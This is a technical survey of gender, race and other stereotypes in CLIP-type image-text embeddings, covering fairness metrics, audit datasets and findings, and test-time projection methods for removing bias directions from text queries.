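# Stereotype directions in image-text embeddings and methods for removing them at test time

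## Shared image-text embeddings and how their bias is measured

Image-text models such as CLIP turn images and sentences into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. These embeddings share one space, the joint embedding space, so a computer can judge how well a picture fits a phrase by comparing their vectors. Photo search, image classification and image generation all use this space. It also encodes social stereotypes. For example, the embedding of "a photo of a nurse" can lie closer to the embeddings of pictures of women than to those of pictures of men, although the phrase doesn't mention gender.

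Gender, race and age are protected attributes, social categories that a system should not rely on without good reason. Many debiasing methods are based on the assumption that embeddings of different groups differ mainly along a few directions (the attribute subspace), so removing those directions from an embedding should also remove the stereotype. Test-time debiasing applies this kind of correction while the model is in use, without retraining it first.

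### How CLIP learns to match pictures and captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The text in each pair had already appeared with the image online, rather than being written as a label for training.

CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each ends by projecting its output into the joint embedding space. The measure of closeness there is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

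$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine equals the dot product.

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every text $j$. Only $N$ of the $N\times N$ combinations are real pairs. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, that leaves about 1.07 billion wrong ones. The loss for image $i$ is

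$$\ell_i=-\ln\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that the training also adjusts. A matching term runs the other way, from each text over all the images, and the total is the average of the two. The loss falls when real pairs move together and wrong pairs move apart, hence the name contrastive training.

The model can lower this loss by learning any regularity that helps it pick the right caption. If most web pictures that appear with the word "nurse" show women, then placing "nurse" near women's faces lowers the loss on average, and no term in the formula separates the job from the gender of the people who usually hold it. Audits have since found many such associations in CLIP.

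### What the similarity scores are for

In zero-shot classification, a model classifies images without any training examples from the task. The user writes one short text per class, typically from the template "A photo of a {label}", and the model assigns each image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

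In text-to-image retrieval, the system ranks a collection of images by their similarity to a single text and returns the top $k$. Most tests of bias in retrieval use neutral queries, such as "a photo of a doctor", that name no protected attribute.

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder of an image-text model. It generates pictures from the text embedding without computing similarity to existing ones, but the embedding still contains the associations learned in contrastive training. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees Across Modalities* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore corrects only the text embeddings when debiasing a generator, and both text and image embeddings for classification and retrieval.

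### Where to intervene

The most thorough remedy is to change the model itself, either by retraining it on better data or by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training with a new objective. Full retraining takes more computing power than most users have. Radford and colleagues needed 256 graphics processors for 12 days to train their largest Vision Transformer, and 592 processors for 18 days to train their largest model of the older ResNet design. Fine-tuning takes far less computation, but Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *BendVLM* that it can overwrite what the model knew before ("catastrophic forgetting") and reduce accuracy on tasks that the fine-tuning data did not cover. This is a serious loss in a model valued for handling tasks it was not specifically trained for. Some researchers avoid the forgetting by freezing CLIP and training a small extra network on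 top of it, though Lian and colleagues object that this adds parameters and computation and usually requires images with attribute labels.

A fixed correction does not change the model. It uses a bias direction, such as gender, that is estimated once and removed from every embedding in the same way, which takes almost no compute. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* that the weakness is using one strength for all queries. A correction strong enough to debias "doctor" may distort queries that had no gender problem, and one weak enough to avoid this leaves "doctor" biased.

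A per-query correction computes a separate adjustment for each text query when it arrives. Gerych and colleagues argue for this because the change that removes the gender association from "nurse" probably differs from the one needed for "handyman". This requires more computation at each search. The distinction between per-query correction and training is not sharp, since Han and colleagues update an encoder's weights for each query, then reset them before the next.

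### Skewed search results: MaxSkew and KL divergence

The usual measure for retrieval comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, devised it for LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. Let $p_a$ be the share of group $a$ that the results ought to have and $\hat p_a$ its actual share among the top $k$. Then

$$\text{Skew}_a@k=\ln\frac{\hat p_a}{p_a},\qquad \text{MaxSkew}@k=\max_a\ \text{Skew}_a@k$$

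Researchers who test CLIP generally set $p_a$ to the group's share of the dataset and average the result over a set of neutral queries. Han et al. and Lian et al. retrieve 1,000 images per query, while Gerych et al. retrieve 500.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two sets of shares as a whole:

$$\text{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,P)=\sum_a \hat p_a\ln\frac{\hat p_a}{p_a}$$

If a dataset is half men and half women, and a query returns 100 images, 80 of them of men, the skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 for men and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 for women. MaxSkew is the larger of the two, 0.470. KL is 0.8 × 0.470 + 0.2 × (−0.916) = 0.193.

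KL can never be the bigger of the two numbers. It is an average of the groups' skews, weighted by their shares of the results, and an average cannot exceed its largest member:

$$\text{KL}=\sum_a \hat p_a\,\text{Skew}_a\ \le\ \sum_a \hat p_a\,\text{MaxSkew}=\text{MaxSkew}$$

KL and MaxSkew are equal when every group that appears in the results has the same skew. If all 100 images showed men, both would be ln 2, or 0.693. KL can't exceed MaxSkew for the same results, so a published table where it does contains an error, perhaps swapped columns or mixed logarithms. Geyik and colleagues, for example, define skew with the natural logarithm, but their worked example gives log(0.5) as about −0.3, which is the base-10 value, instead of −0.69. The check does not apply to NDKL, which averages KL over every length of the list from the first result down, with more weight on the top, and can exceed the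 MaxSkew at a single cut-off.

MaxSkew measures only the most favoured group, so in the example it reflects the men's surplus and not the women's larger proportional loss. It can also be low when a small group is missing from the results. If the missing group makes up 5% of the dataset and the others keep their relative proportions, MaxSkew is only 0.051. Geyik and colleagues also define MinSkew, the lowest skew of any group, which would detect this. MaxSkew values are also not comparable between attributes. A value of 0.5 means that 82% of the results show one gender if the dataset is split equally between two genders, but that only 24% show one race if it is split equally among seven races.

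A model can also score well on fairness by returning images in random order, which gives a MaxSkew close to zero for any query. So any fairness score needs a measure of utility beside it, such as accuracy on ImageNet or Recall@K, the share of captions whose own image is among the top $K$ results.

### Decisions and errors

For classification the standard definitions come from work on loans and hiring. Write $\hat Y$ for the model's decision, $Y$ for the truth and $A$ for the protected attribute, each with the values 0 and 1. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often each group gets the positive decision:

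$$\Delta_{\text{DP}}=\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)\big|$$

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among people for whom the positive decision is correct:

$$\Delta_{\text{EO}}=\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=1)\big|$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity as a replacement for demographic parity, which they criticized for two reasons. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates were equal. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups differ in how often $Y=1$.

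With more than two classes, each class has its own gap, and the measured bias depends on how these gaps are combined. Lian and colleagues report that when plain CLIP sorts pictures of people into 18 occupations, the equal opportunity gap between men and women averages 8.9 percentage points across the occupations but reaches 49.8 points for the worst one.

Generated images have no reference dataset whose shares could serve as the target, so Lian and colleagues measure the distance from equal shares, $\sqrt{\sum_g(\hat p_g-1/n)^2}$ for $n$ groups. They call this statistical parity, a term that usually means the same as demographic parity. A set of 100 images showing 80 men and 20 women scores 0.42.

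Worst-group accuracy drops comparison altogether and reports the accuracy for whichever group does worst:

$$\min_g\ P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g)$$

The groups $G$ often combine an attribute with a class. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an ordinary image classifier to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. It was right 94.8% of the time on average, but only 41.1% of the time in its worst group. The smallest group, blond men, made up just 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, so errors on such a group barely affect an average. Worst-group accuracy has an advantage over gaps between groups, because a model can close a gap by getting worse at the group it used to handle well, but it can't raise its worst-group accuracy that way. Gerych and colleagues use a related measure, worst-group AUC, where AUC is the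 chance that a random image that fits the query scores above a random one that doesn't.

### Fair in which sense?

These measures reflect at least three different goals: matching the dataset's shares, showing groups equally, and being equally accurate for each group. In an invented example, a collection has 1,000 photographs, 600 of men and 400 of women. Of these photographs, 100 show doctors, 70 men and 30 women. A user searches for "a photo of a doctor" and gets 100 results. Matching the dataset requires 40 women, equal display requires 50, and a flawless search returns the 100 doctors, of whom 30 are women. The flawless list has an equal opportunity gap of zero but a MaxSkew of 0.154 relative to the dataset's shares. Reducing MaxSkew to zero would require including at least ten women who are not doctors.

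Geyik and colleagues faced this choice at LinkedIn and used the *qualified* candidates as their target, which corresponds roughly to equal opportunity; using all candidates would have meant demographic parity. In a three-week trial, re-ranking raised the proportion of searches with representative results from 33% to 95%, with no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or candidates accepted. This is encouraging, but it concerns the easier target. Equal display may well be the better aim when someone is browsing pictures of doctors rather than hiring one, but a method that achieves one aim can fail at another.

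### The datasets and their labels

Six datasets recur in this literature.

- FairFace has 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, which Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, collected with a view to balancing seven race groups, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the race, gender and age group of each.
- UTKFace has over 20,000 faces from the web with an age in years, one of two genders and one of five race categories, as *Age and Gender Prediction using Deep CNNs and Transfer Learning* (2021) describes it, and the race and gender labels do not come from the people pictured.
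- CelebA has about 200,000 celebrity faces, for which paid adult participants supplied 40 labels such as hair colour and gender, according to *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), but none for race.
- FACET, from Meta AI, has about 32,000 images of people with labels for 52 occupations and for perceived gender, age and skin tone.
- Flickr30K has 31,783 everyday photographs with up to five human-written captions each and no gender labels, so Lian and colleagues infer gender from caption words such as "man" or "lady" and then replace those words with "person" to make neutral queries.
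- COCO 2017 also has five human-written captions per image, and several annotators have labelled perceived gender and skin tone in a subset of 28,316 images.

The face datasets don't identify anyone as a doctor or nurse, so no FairFace picture is a correct answer to "a photo of a doctor". The natural baseline is therefore each group's share of the dataset, and those shares are not always even. Women make up 47% of FairFace's training images and 41% of UTKFace's in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). A search of that UTKFace set that returned 59% men would have a MaxSkew of zero, the best possible score.

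The captioned datasets do have right answers, but filtering leaves them small. Lian and colleagues have 1,368 image-text pairs left from COCO and retrieve 1,000 at a time, nearly three quarters of the pool. A group's share of the retrieved images can therefore be at most 1.368 times its share of the pool, so MaxSkew cannot exceed 0.31 however biased the model is.

Nearly all the gender labels are binary, and nearly all record how a person looked to a stranger. Gerych and colleagues call them a noisy signal for identity. Cleaning the data also removes the people who are hardest to classify. Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if two of three workers agreed, sent the remaining faces to three new workers, and discarded a face if the new workers could not agree either. FACET includes people labelled non-binary or unsure, but Lian and colleagues leave them out for consistency with earlier studies.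 In their human check of generated images, they replaced any picture whose gender the three annotators disagreed on, until all three agreed.

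## How audits found gender and other stereotypes in the embeddings

An embedding can carry information about gender without associating neutral concepts with one gender. A linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on embeddings, tests for this information by trying to tell pictures of women from pictures of men. A search engine needs the information to answer the query "a photo of a woman". An embedding has a stereotype association when it places a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of a nurse", closer to pictures of one gender than the other.

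The arithmetic shows how the two come apart. Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_M$ be the average embeddings of images of women and of men, and $t$ the embedding of a neutral text. All the individual embeddings have length one, so the text's average similarity to women minus its average similarity to men is

$$\underset{x\in F}{\text{mean}}\cos(t,x)-\underset{y\in M}{\text{mean}}\cos(t,y)=t\cdot(\mu_F-\mu_M)$$

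In an invented two-dimensional example, the average image embedding is (0.3, 0.8) for women and (−0.3, 0.8) for men. A text embedding at (0, 1) has the same dot product with both averages, while one at (0.2, 0.98) has a dot product 0.12 higher with the women's average. The image embeddings are the same in both cases, so a probe can predict gender from them equally well. Correcting only the text embedding can therefore remove the difference in dot products without making gender any harder to predict from the images.

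### Faces sorted into offensive categories

Radford and colleagues acknowledged that CLIP had learned "many social biases" from unfiltered web data. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) ran a separate OpenAI audit, *Evaluating CLIP*, in which the model sorted 10,000 FairFace pictures into 21 categories. Fourteen were combinations of race and gender, three were related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human, such as "animal" and "gorilla". CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of all faces but 14.4% of Black faces. It gave a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

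These rates depend heavily on the list of labels. When Agarwal and colleagues added the label "child", the share of 10-to-19-year-olds with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, although no existing embedding had changed. The results by race are also hard to interpret. White faces got crime labels more often than Black faces (24.9% against 16.4%), but a face can get the label "criminal" either because that label fits well or because the correct label fits badly. The second explanation is plausible, since *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that CLIP links the label "white" to White people less strongly than it links other racial labels to their groups.

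Agarwal and colleagues also matched photographs of members of the US Congress with 300 occupations. When they counted only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the labels for both genders were mostly sensible, such as "lawmaker". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A classifier that reports only the most probable label would hide these weaker associations, but they can still affect a search for "housekeeper" because the search ranks every picture.

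### Word lists: So-B-IT and MMBias

Hamidieh and colleagues tested many more concepts. Their list, So-B-IT, has 374 words in ten categories, including occupation, behaviour and criminal justice. They put each word into a short caption, retrieved the 100 most similar FairFace pictures and counted the groups. They did this for four CLIP-type models and also scored how strongly a caption $c$ is associated with a group $G$ within the whole dataset $D$:

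$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in G}\cos(c,x)-\text{mean}_{x\in D\setminus G}\cos(c,x)}{\text{std}_{x\in D}\cos(c,x)}$$

Because of the denominator, the score measures the lean in standard deviations. In OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION-2B dataset, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern faces. If the similarities are roughly bell-shaped, a random Middle Eastern face is closer to "terrorist" than a random other face is about 78% of the time. "Ambitious" scored 0.53 for men, and "bossy" scored 0.60 for women. More than half of the pictures retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women, and counting gender and race separately would not have shown this pattern well.

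Some of the highest scores reflect a word's meaning rather than a stereotype in the sense used here. "Oriental" scored 1.14 for East Asian faces, but the word is an old-fashioned racial label, so a model that has learned its meaning will give this result. The occupation scores are better evidence of stereotypes because a FairFace picture shows only a face, which doesn't indicate the person's job.

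One of the four models, DebiasCLIP, had extra training to reduce gender bias. It showed the least gender bias and the most racial bias, and Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that debiasing one attribute can make another worse. A difference in architecture weakens their comparison. DebiasCLIP is a modified ViT-B/16 model, while the ordinary OpenAI model in the audit is a ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches, so the two would probably have differed somewhat even without debiasing.

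In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) released MMBias, a set of about 3,500 Flickr images and 350 phrases covering religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation, which had received little attention. They scored each image by comparing it with pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect size was the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation over both groups. Muslim images were more strongly associated with unpleasant words than Christian images were, with an effect size of 1.72. The same was true of images of LGBTQ people compared with heterosexual people (1.67) and of people with a mental disability compared with people with no disability (1.48).

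These effect sizes are close to the maximum, which is 2 for two groups of equal size and is reached when all the scores within each group are the same. At 1.72, again assuming bell-shaped scores, a random Muslim image would have a more unpleasant score than a random image from the other group about 99% of the time. The pictures may explain part of this. Janghorbani and de Melo collected them by keyword, and a Flickr photograph tagged with a mental disability may well show someone in distress, for whom "unhappy" is a fair description. MMBias therefore measures how the model responds both to a group and to the way Flickr users depict it.

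### Recognizing the same object beside a man or a woman

Bias can also appear as uneven accuracy on ordinary objects. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) used 25,215 pictures labelled for 408 concepts to compare how well models recognized each concept in pictures of men and of women. They tested CLIP and two systems built on it, the object detector Detic and the segmentation model LSeg, which assigns a concept to every pixel. All three recognized neckties better in pictures of men. Averaged over all concepts, there was almost no gap, because the models recognized some concepts better in pictures of men and others better in pictures of women.

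To check whether the gaps were specific to one dataset, Hall and colleagues repeated the test on COCO. CLIP's gap was larger than five points and in the same direction in both datasets for 20 kinds of object, and Detic's was for 15. The gaps also tended to match gender associations in word2vec, an older model trained only on text. However, the average precision they measured tends to be lower for rarer objects, even if the model ranks pictures equally well. Neckties are presumably rarer in pictures of women, so some of the gap may be due to that rarity. Hall and colleagues also found that what is labeled a necktie can differ between men and women.

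### Where the associations come from

Researchers could look for the cause in public training data. Hamidieh and colleagues selected LAION captions that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69.0% of those with "nurse" and 25.8% of those with "CEO". Captions often omit gender, so *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million people detected in the images. In images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times the overall share.

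They then tested whether such counts predict what a model learns. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they compared the proportion of women in the matching training images with the category's gender lean in CLIP. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation, depending on the test images, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. This is strong evidence that gender stereotypes largely follow how often words and genders appear together, although a correlation can't exclude other causes. The results for race were inconclusive because too few concepts appeared often enough with people who were not White.

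Comparisons between models also point to the training data as a source of bias. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The training dataset predicted the strength of the associations, while the architecture and the number of parameters had no significant effect. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve accuracy tended to be more biased, and a neural network filter had the strongest effect.

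### Newer encoders

Better data can reduce at least some of the bias. SigLIP is a family of encoders from Google that work much like CLIP. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), one first-generation model matched pictures of random objects with "men" rather than "women" more than 85.5% of the time, 35.5 points above an even split. The developers adjusted the second generation's training data to reduce gender bias, and the excess for a model of the same size was 7.3 points. This is a large reduction in the tendency to default to men, but it is little evidence of a change in occupational stereotypes. A model that matched half of all objects with men and half with women would score zero, however stereotyped the two halves were. Larger models also had less of this bias, whereas Ghate and colleagues found no effect of size, perhaps because they measured associations with pleasantness instead.

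Two other audits found stereotypes in specialized settings. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), whose title states its main result, tested four CLIP and OpenCLIP models with neutral prompts such as "Photo of a dentist". *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025) compared multilingual models. NLLB-CLIP, which uses a single text encoder for all languages, carried English gender stereotypes into Turkish, Farsi and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender. Models with separate components for each language largely avoided this, but were more biased in languages with little training data.

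### Three ways to estimate a direction

To correct a lean, most methods need an estimate of the attribute subspace. The cheapest estimate uses a pair of prompts that differ only in the attribute:

$$v=T(\text{"a photo of a woman"})-T(\text{"a photo of a man"})$$

where $T$ is the text encoder. The subtraction cancels what the prompts share, and averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of any one wording. An attribute without a natural opposite can use a neutral phrase as the second prompt. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), for example, subtracts "a face" from "a face with eyeglasses". This requires no images, but the result includes whatever else web captions associate with the word "woman".

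A second estimate, from labelled images, is the difference between the group averages, $\mu_F-\mu_M$. This vector also determines a neutral text's lean in the formula above, so the audits that compare average similarities were already measuring along it. However, the groups may differ in ways other than gender. If the women in the reference set smile more often than the men, part of the direction will represent smiling.

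Principal component analysis can find several directions at once. Given $n$ pairs that differ only in gender, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", let $d_i$ be the difference between the two embeddings in pair $i$. The first component is the unit vector $v$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v\cdot d_i)^2$$

as large as possible. The next component does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The user must decide how many to keep: too few leave part of the attribute behind, and too many remove unrelated content. For race, the analysis can start from the group averages after subtracting their common mean. Seven groups then give at most six directions.

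### A tie that turned floral

In *Zero-shot Image Captioning by Anchor-augmented Vision-Language Space Alignment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show that a gender direction may also contain stereotypes about clothing. They trained a language model to write captions from CLIP embeddings, and its caption for a photograph of a man described a checkered tie. They then subtracted the embedding of "a photo of a man" from the image's embedding and added that of "a photo of a woman". The new caption described a woman and a floral tie.

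Wang and colleagues regard this as a stereotype in CLIP, since a tie's pattern should not depend on its wearer's gender. If they are right, a method that removes this direction from an image will also remove some information about patterns. But this is a single example, and the floral tie may have come from the language model, which had learned from captions that perhaps often mention women and flowers together. In their other example, changing a dog into a cat also replaced the dog's frisbee with a tennis racket. Since tennis rackets are not a stereotype about cats, adding and subtracting embeddings may simply disturb details. A more careful test would vary the size of the step and compare the results with random steps of the same length. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (2025) varies the step size for a direction that separates real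 objects from toys and statues.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

Wang and colleagues applied a direction derived from text to an image, which assumes that text and image embeddings encode gender the same way. However, images and texts occupy separate regions of the joint embedding space, a separation known as the modality gap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* that two images, or two texts, are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text.

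Search works despite the gap because it ranks images against one another. Adding the same vector $m$ to every image embedding changes each image's similarity to a text $t$ by the same amount, $t\cdot m$ (ignoring the rescaling to length one), so the ranking stays the same. A constant gap also doesn't affect a direction computed by subtracting paired text prompts, because the offset cancels.

Removing the gender direction found in text embeddings doesn't fully remove the difference between women and men in image embeddings if that difference has another direction there. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, for example, the removal leaves sin 60°, or 87%, of the original distance between the average image embeddings of the two groups. A probe could still detect gender in the image embeddings, and the embedding of a neutral text could still have a component along the remaining difference.

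Some evidence suggests that associations differ between images and text. Ghate and colleagues found that CLIP models tended to associate older people with pleasantness in images, but younger people in text. In MMBias, the comparison of Mexicans with Arabs slightly disfavours Mexicans in text (0.24) and clearly disfavours Arabs in images (−0.92). Neither result measures the angle between two directions, and the test materials may explain the differences. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the names representing older people were too rare in the training text, and MMBias has only 20 phrases per group. Still, anyone who takes a direction from text should test it on images before relying on it there.

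### Are concepts really linear?

Removing a direction makes sense only if the model represents concepts as directions to begin with. Papadimitriou and colleagues examined this in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each embedding $x$ from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

$$x\approx\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad \text{with most } z_i=0$$

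Each $d_i$ is a "concept", and $z_i$ is its strength in that embedding. The dictionary for SigLIP 2 had 4,096 concepts, of which 512 accounted for about 99% of the total strength. Complete dictionaries trained from different random starting points had an average similarity of only 0.16, but the similarity was 0.92 for the 512 strongest concepts. These 512 concepts therefore seem to be real features of the model rather than accidents of one training run.

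Nearly all of the strength belonged to concepts that were active almost only for images or almost only for texts. Many of these concepts had directions almost at right angles to those that separate images from texts, so they encoded more than the type of input. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest concepts for each input, so a small but consistent difference in strength can make a concept appear mostly for images.

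Images and texts can still match through pairs of concepts. Papadimitriou and colleagues give each pair a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly the two are active together in matching images and captions by the cosine between their directions:

$$B_{ij}=\text{mean}\big(z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The image concept for surfboards, for instance, connects to a cluster of caption concepts. If gender has the same structure, removing one text direction would weaken several image concepts without eliminating any of them. Papadimitriou and colleagues did not test this for protected attributes, though they mention "two women", which combines gender with number, as the kind of concept that appears reliably. Rare concepts, such as yaks, were often coherent but changed from one training run to the next, so a direction for a group that seldom appears in the data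 may be much harder to identify than one for gender.

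## Removing one fixed gender direction from the text query

The simplest test-time correction estimates a gender direction once and subtracts it from every query. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea before CLIP existed, using word2vec vectors learned from Google News, which represent each word with 300 fixed numbers.

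### From words to sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and ran a principal component analysis on the differences. The differences weren't parallel, partly because some words have other meanings (to "man" a station), but a single component $g$ accounted for most of the variation. They then replaced the vector $w$ of every gender-neutral word with

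$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

which has no component along $g$. Words with a gender in their definition, such as "queen", kept theirs. A further step adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. Before that, "babysit" had been much closer to "grandmother".

Crowd workers rated 150 analogies to "she" and "he" generated from the vectors, and judged 19% to be stereotypes before the correction and 6% after it. The corrected vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

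Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remained after the correction. They took the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards one gender and clustered their corrected vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". An image search could have the same problem if pictures of women share the features that these words still have in common.

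Sentences need an extra step because a sentence encoder has no fixed vector for a word. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) put gendered words into sentence templates and compared the resulting sentences, assuming that one bias subspace holds for all sentences. Varied templates from real text reduced bias more than simple ones, but the early work on images and text mostly used simple templates.

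### The projection formula

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, brought the method to CLIP's text encoder. It needs no images, labels or training. The user writes a few prompts that describe the attribute, puts their embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$, and computes

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a query embedding $z$, the product $A^\top z$ lists the dot products of $z$ with each prompt, $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ corrects for the overlap between the prompts, and the final $A$ turns the result back into a vector. That vector is the part of $z$ that some combination of the prompts can reproduce. $P_0z$ is the rest. With a single column $v$ of length one, the formula reduces to $z-(v\cdot z)v$, as in the word vectors.

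In a two-dimensional example, let gender be the first axis, so $A$ has the single column (1, 0). The query "a photo of a doctor" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a male doctor's picture is at (0.5, 0.866), and a female doctor's is at (−0.5, 0.866). The man's picture scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.993, and the woman's scores 0.393. The projection turns the query into (0, 0.8), and rescaling it to length one gives (0, 1). Both pictures now score 0.866.

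In practice, Chuang and colleagues use the prompt embeddings themselves as columns, not the differences between them. For the celebrity faces of CelebA, they used six prompts, including "A photo of a man", "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a female celebrity". This removes more than gender, because the span of any two vectors contains their sum as well as their difference. The difference between "man" and "woman" is mostly gender, but the sum reflects what the two prompts share, such as being a photo of a person. If the two prompts in the example were at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), they would span the whole plane, and the projection would delete the query completely.

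Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so removing one direction leaves most of the query intact. The loss may hardly matter in a collection of portraits, but it could make people harder to find in one that also includes pictures without people. Lian and colleagues raise this objection to prompts that name the occupation, such as "a photo of a female doctor", because the span of those prompts also contains "doctor".

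### Pulling "male doctor" and "female doctor" together

A few prompts may also describe an attribute badly, and Chuang and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg on this risk. Their remedy, which they call calibration, uses $n$ text pairs that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". With $d_i$ as the difference between the two embeddings in pair $i$, they look for the matrix $P$ that minimizes

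$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Pd_i\|^2$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection. The second pulls the members of each pair together, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The solution needs no iterative training:

$$P^*=P_0\,(I+\lambda C)^{-1},\qquad C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i d_i^\top$$

The factor after $P_0$ works like a gradual version of principal component analysis. If $s$ is the average squared length of the pair differences along one of their principal components, the factor multiplies the query's component in that direction by $1/(1+\lambda s)$. With $\lambda$ = 1,000, Chuang and colleagues' setting for classification and search, the query's component shrinks to about 1% of its size when $s$ = 0.1 and to half when $s$ = 0.001. The user doesn't have to choose how many components to remove, though the choice of $\lambda$ partly serves the same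 purpose.

If the two-dimensional example uses one pair that differs by (1, 0) and omits $P_0$, setting $\lambda$ = 1 halves the query's gender component, from 0.6 to 0.3. After rescaling, the two pictures score 0.986 and 0.635. With $\lambda$ = 1,000, the component is practically zero.

Later papers call the plain version Orth-Proj and the calibrated one Orth-Cal or Orth-Cali.

### Results for classification

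Chuang and colleagues tested both versions on two classification tasks in which an irrelevant feature misleads the model. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the irrelevant feature is gender. CLIP's embedding for the blond class had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the female prompt and 0.77 with the male one. The Waterbirds task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the irrelevant feature is the background. The table shows accuracy in percent for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

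| Correction | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| Plain projection | 48.1 | 83.6 | 61.4 | 86.4 |
| Calibrated | 74.0 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Calibrated, pairs without class names | 57.5 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 85.2 |

The plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 14.5 points while average accuracy rose. It may have shifted the boundary between the two classes so that the classifier answered "dark" more often. Because most of the faces are not blond, this would raise average accuracy but lower accuracy on blond people.

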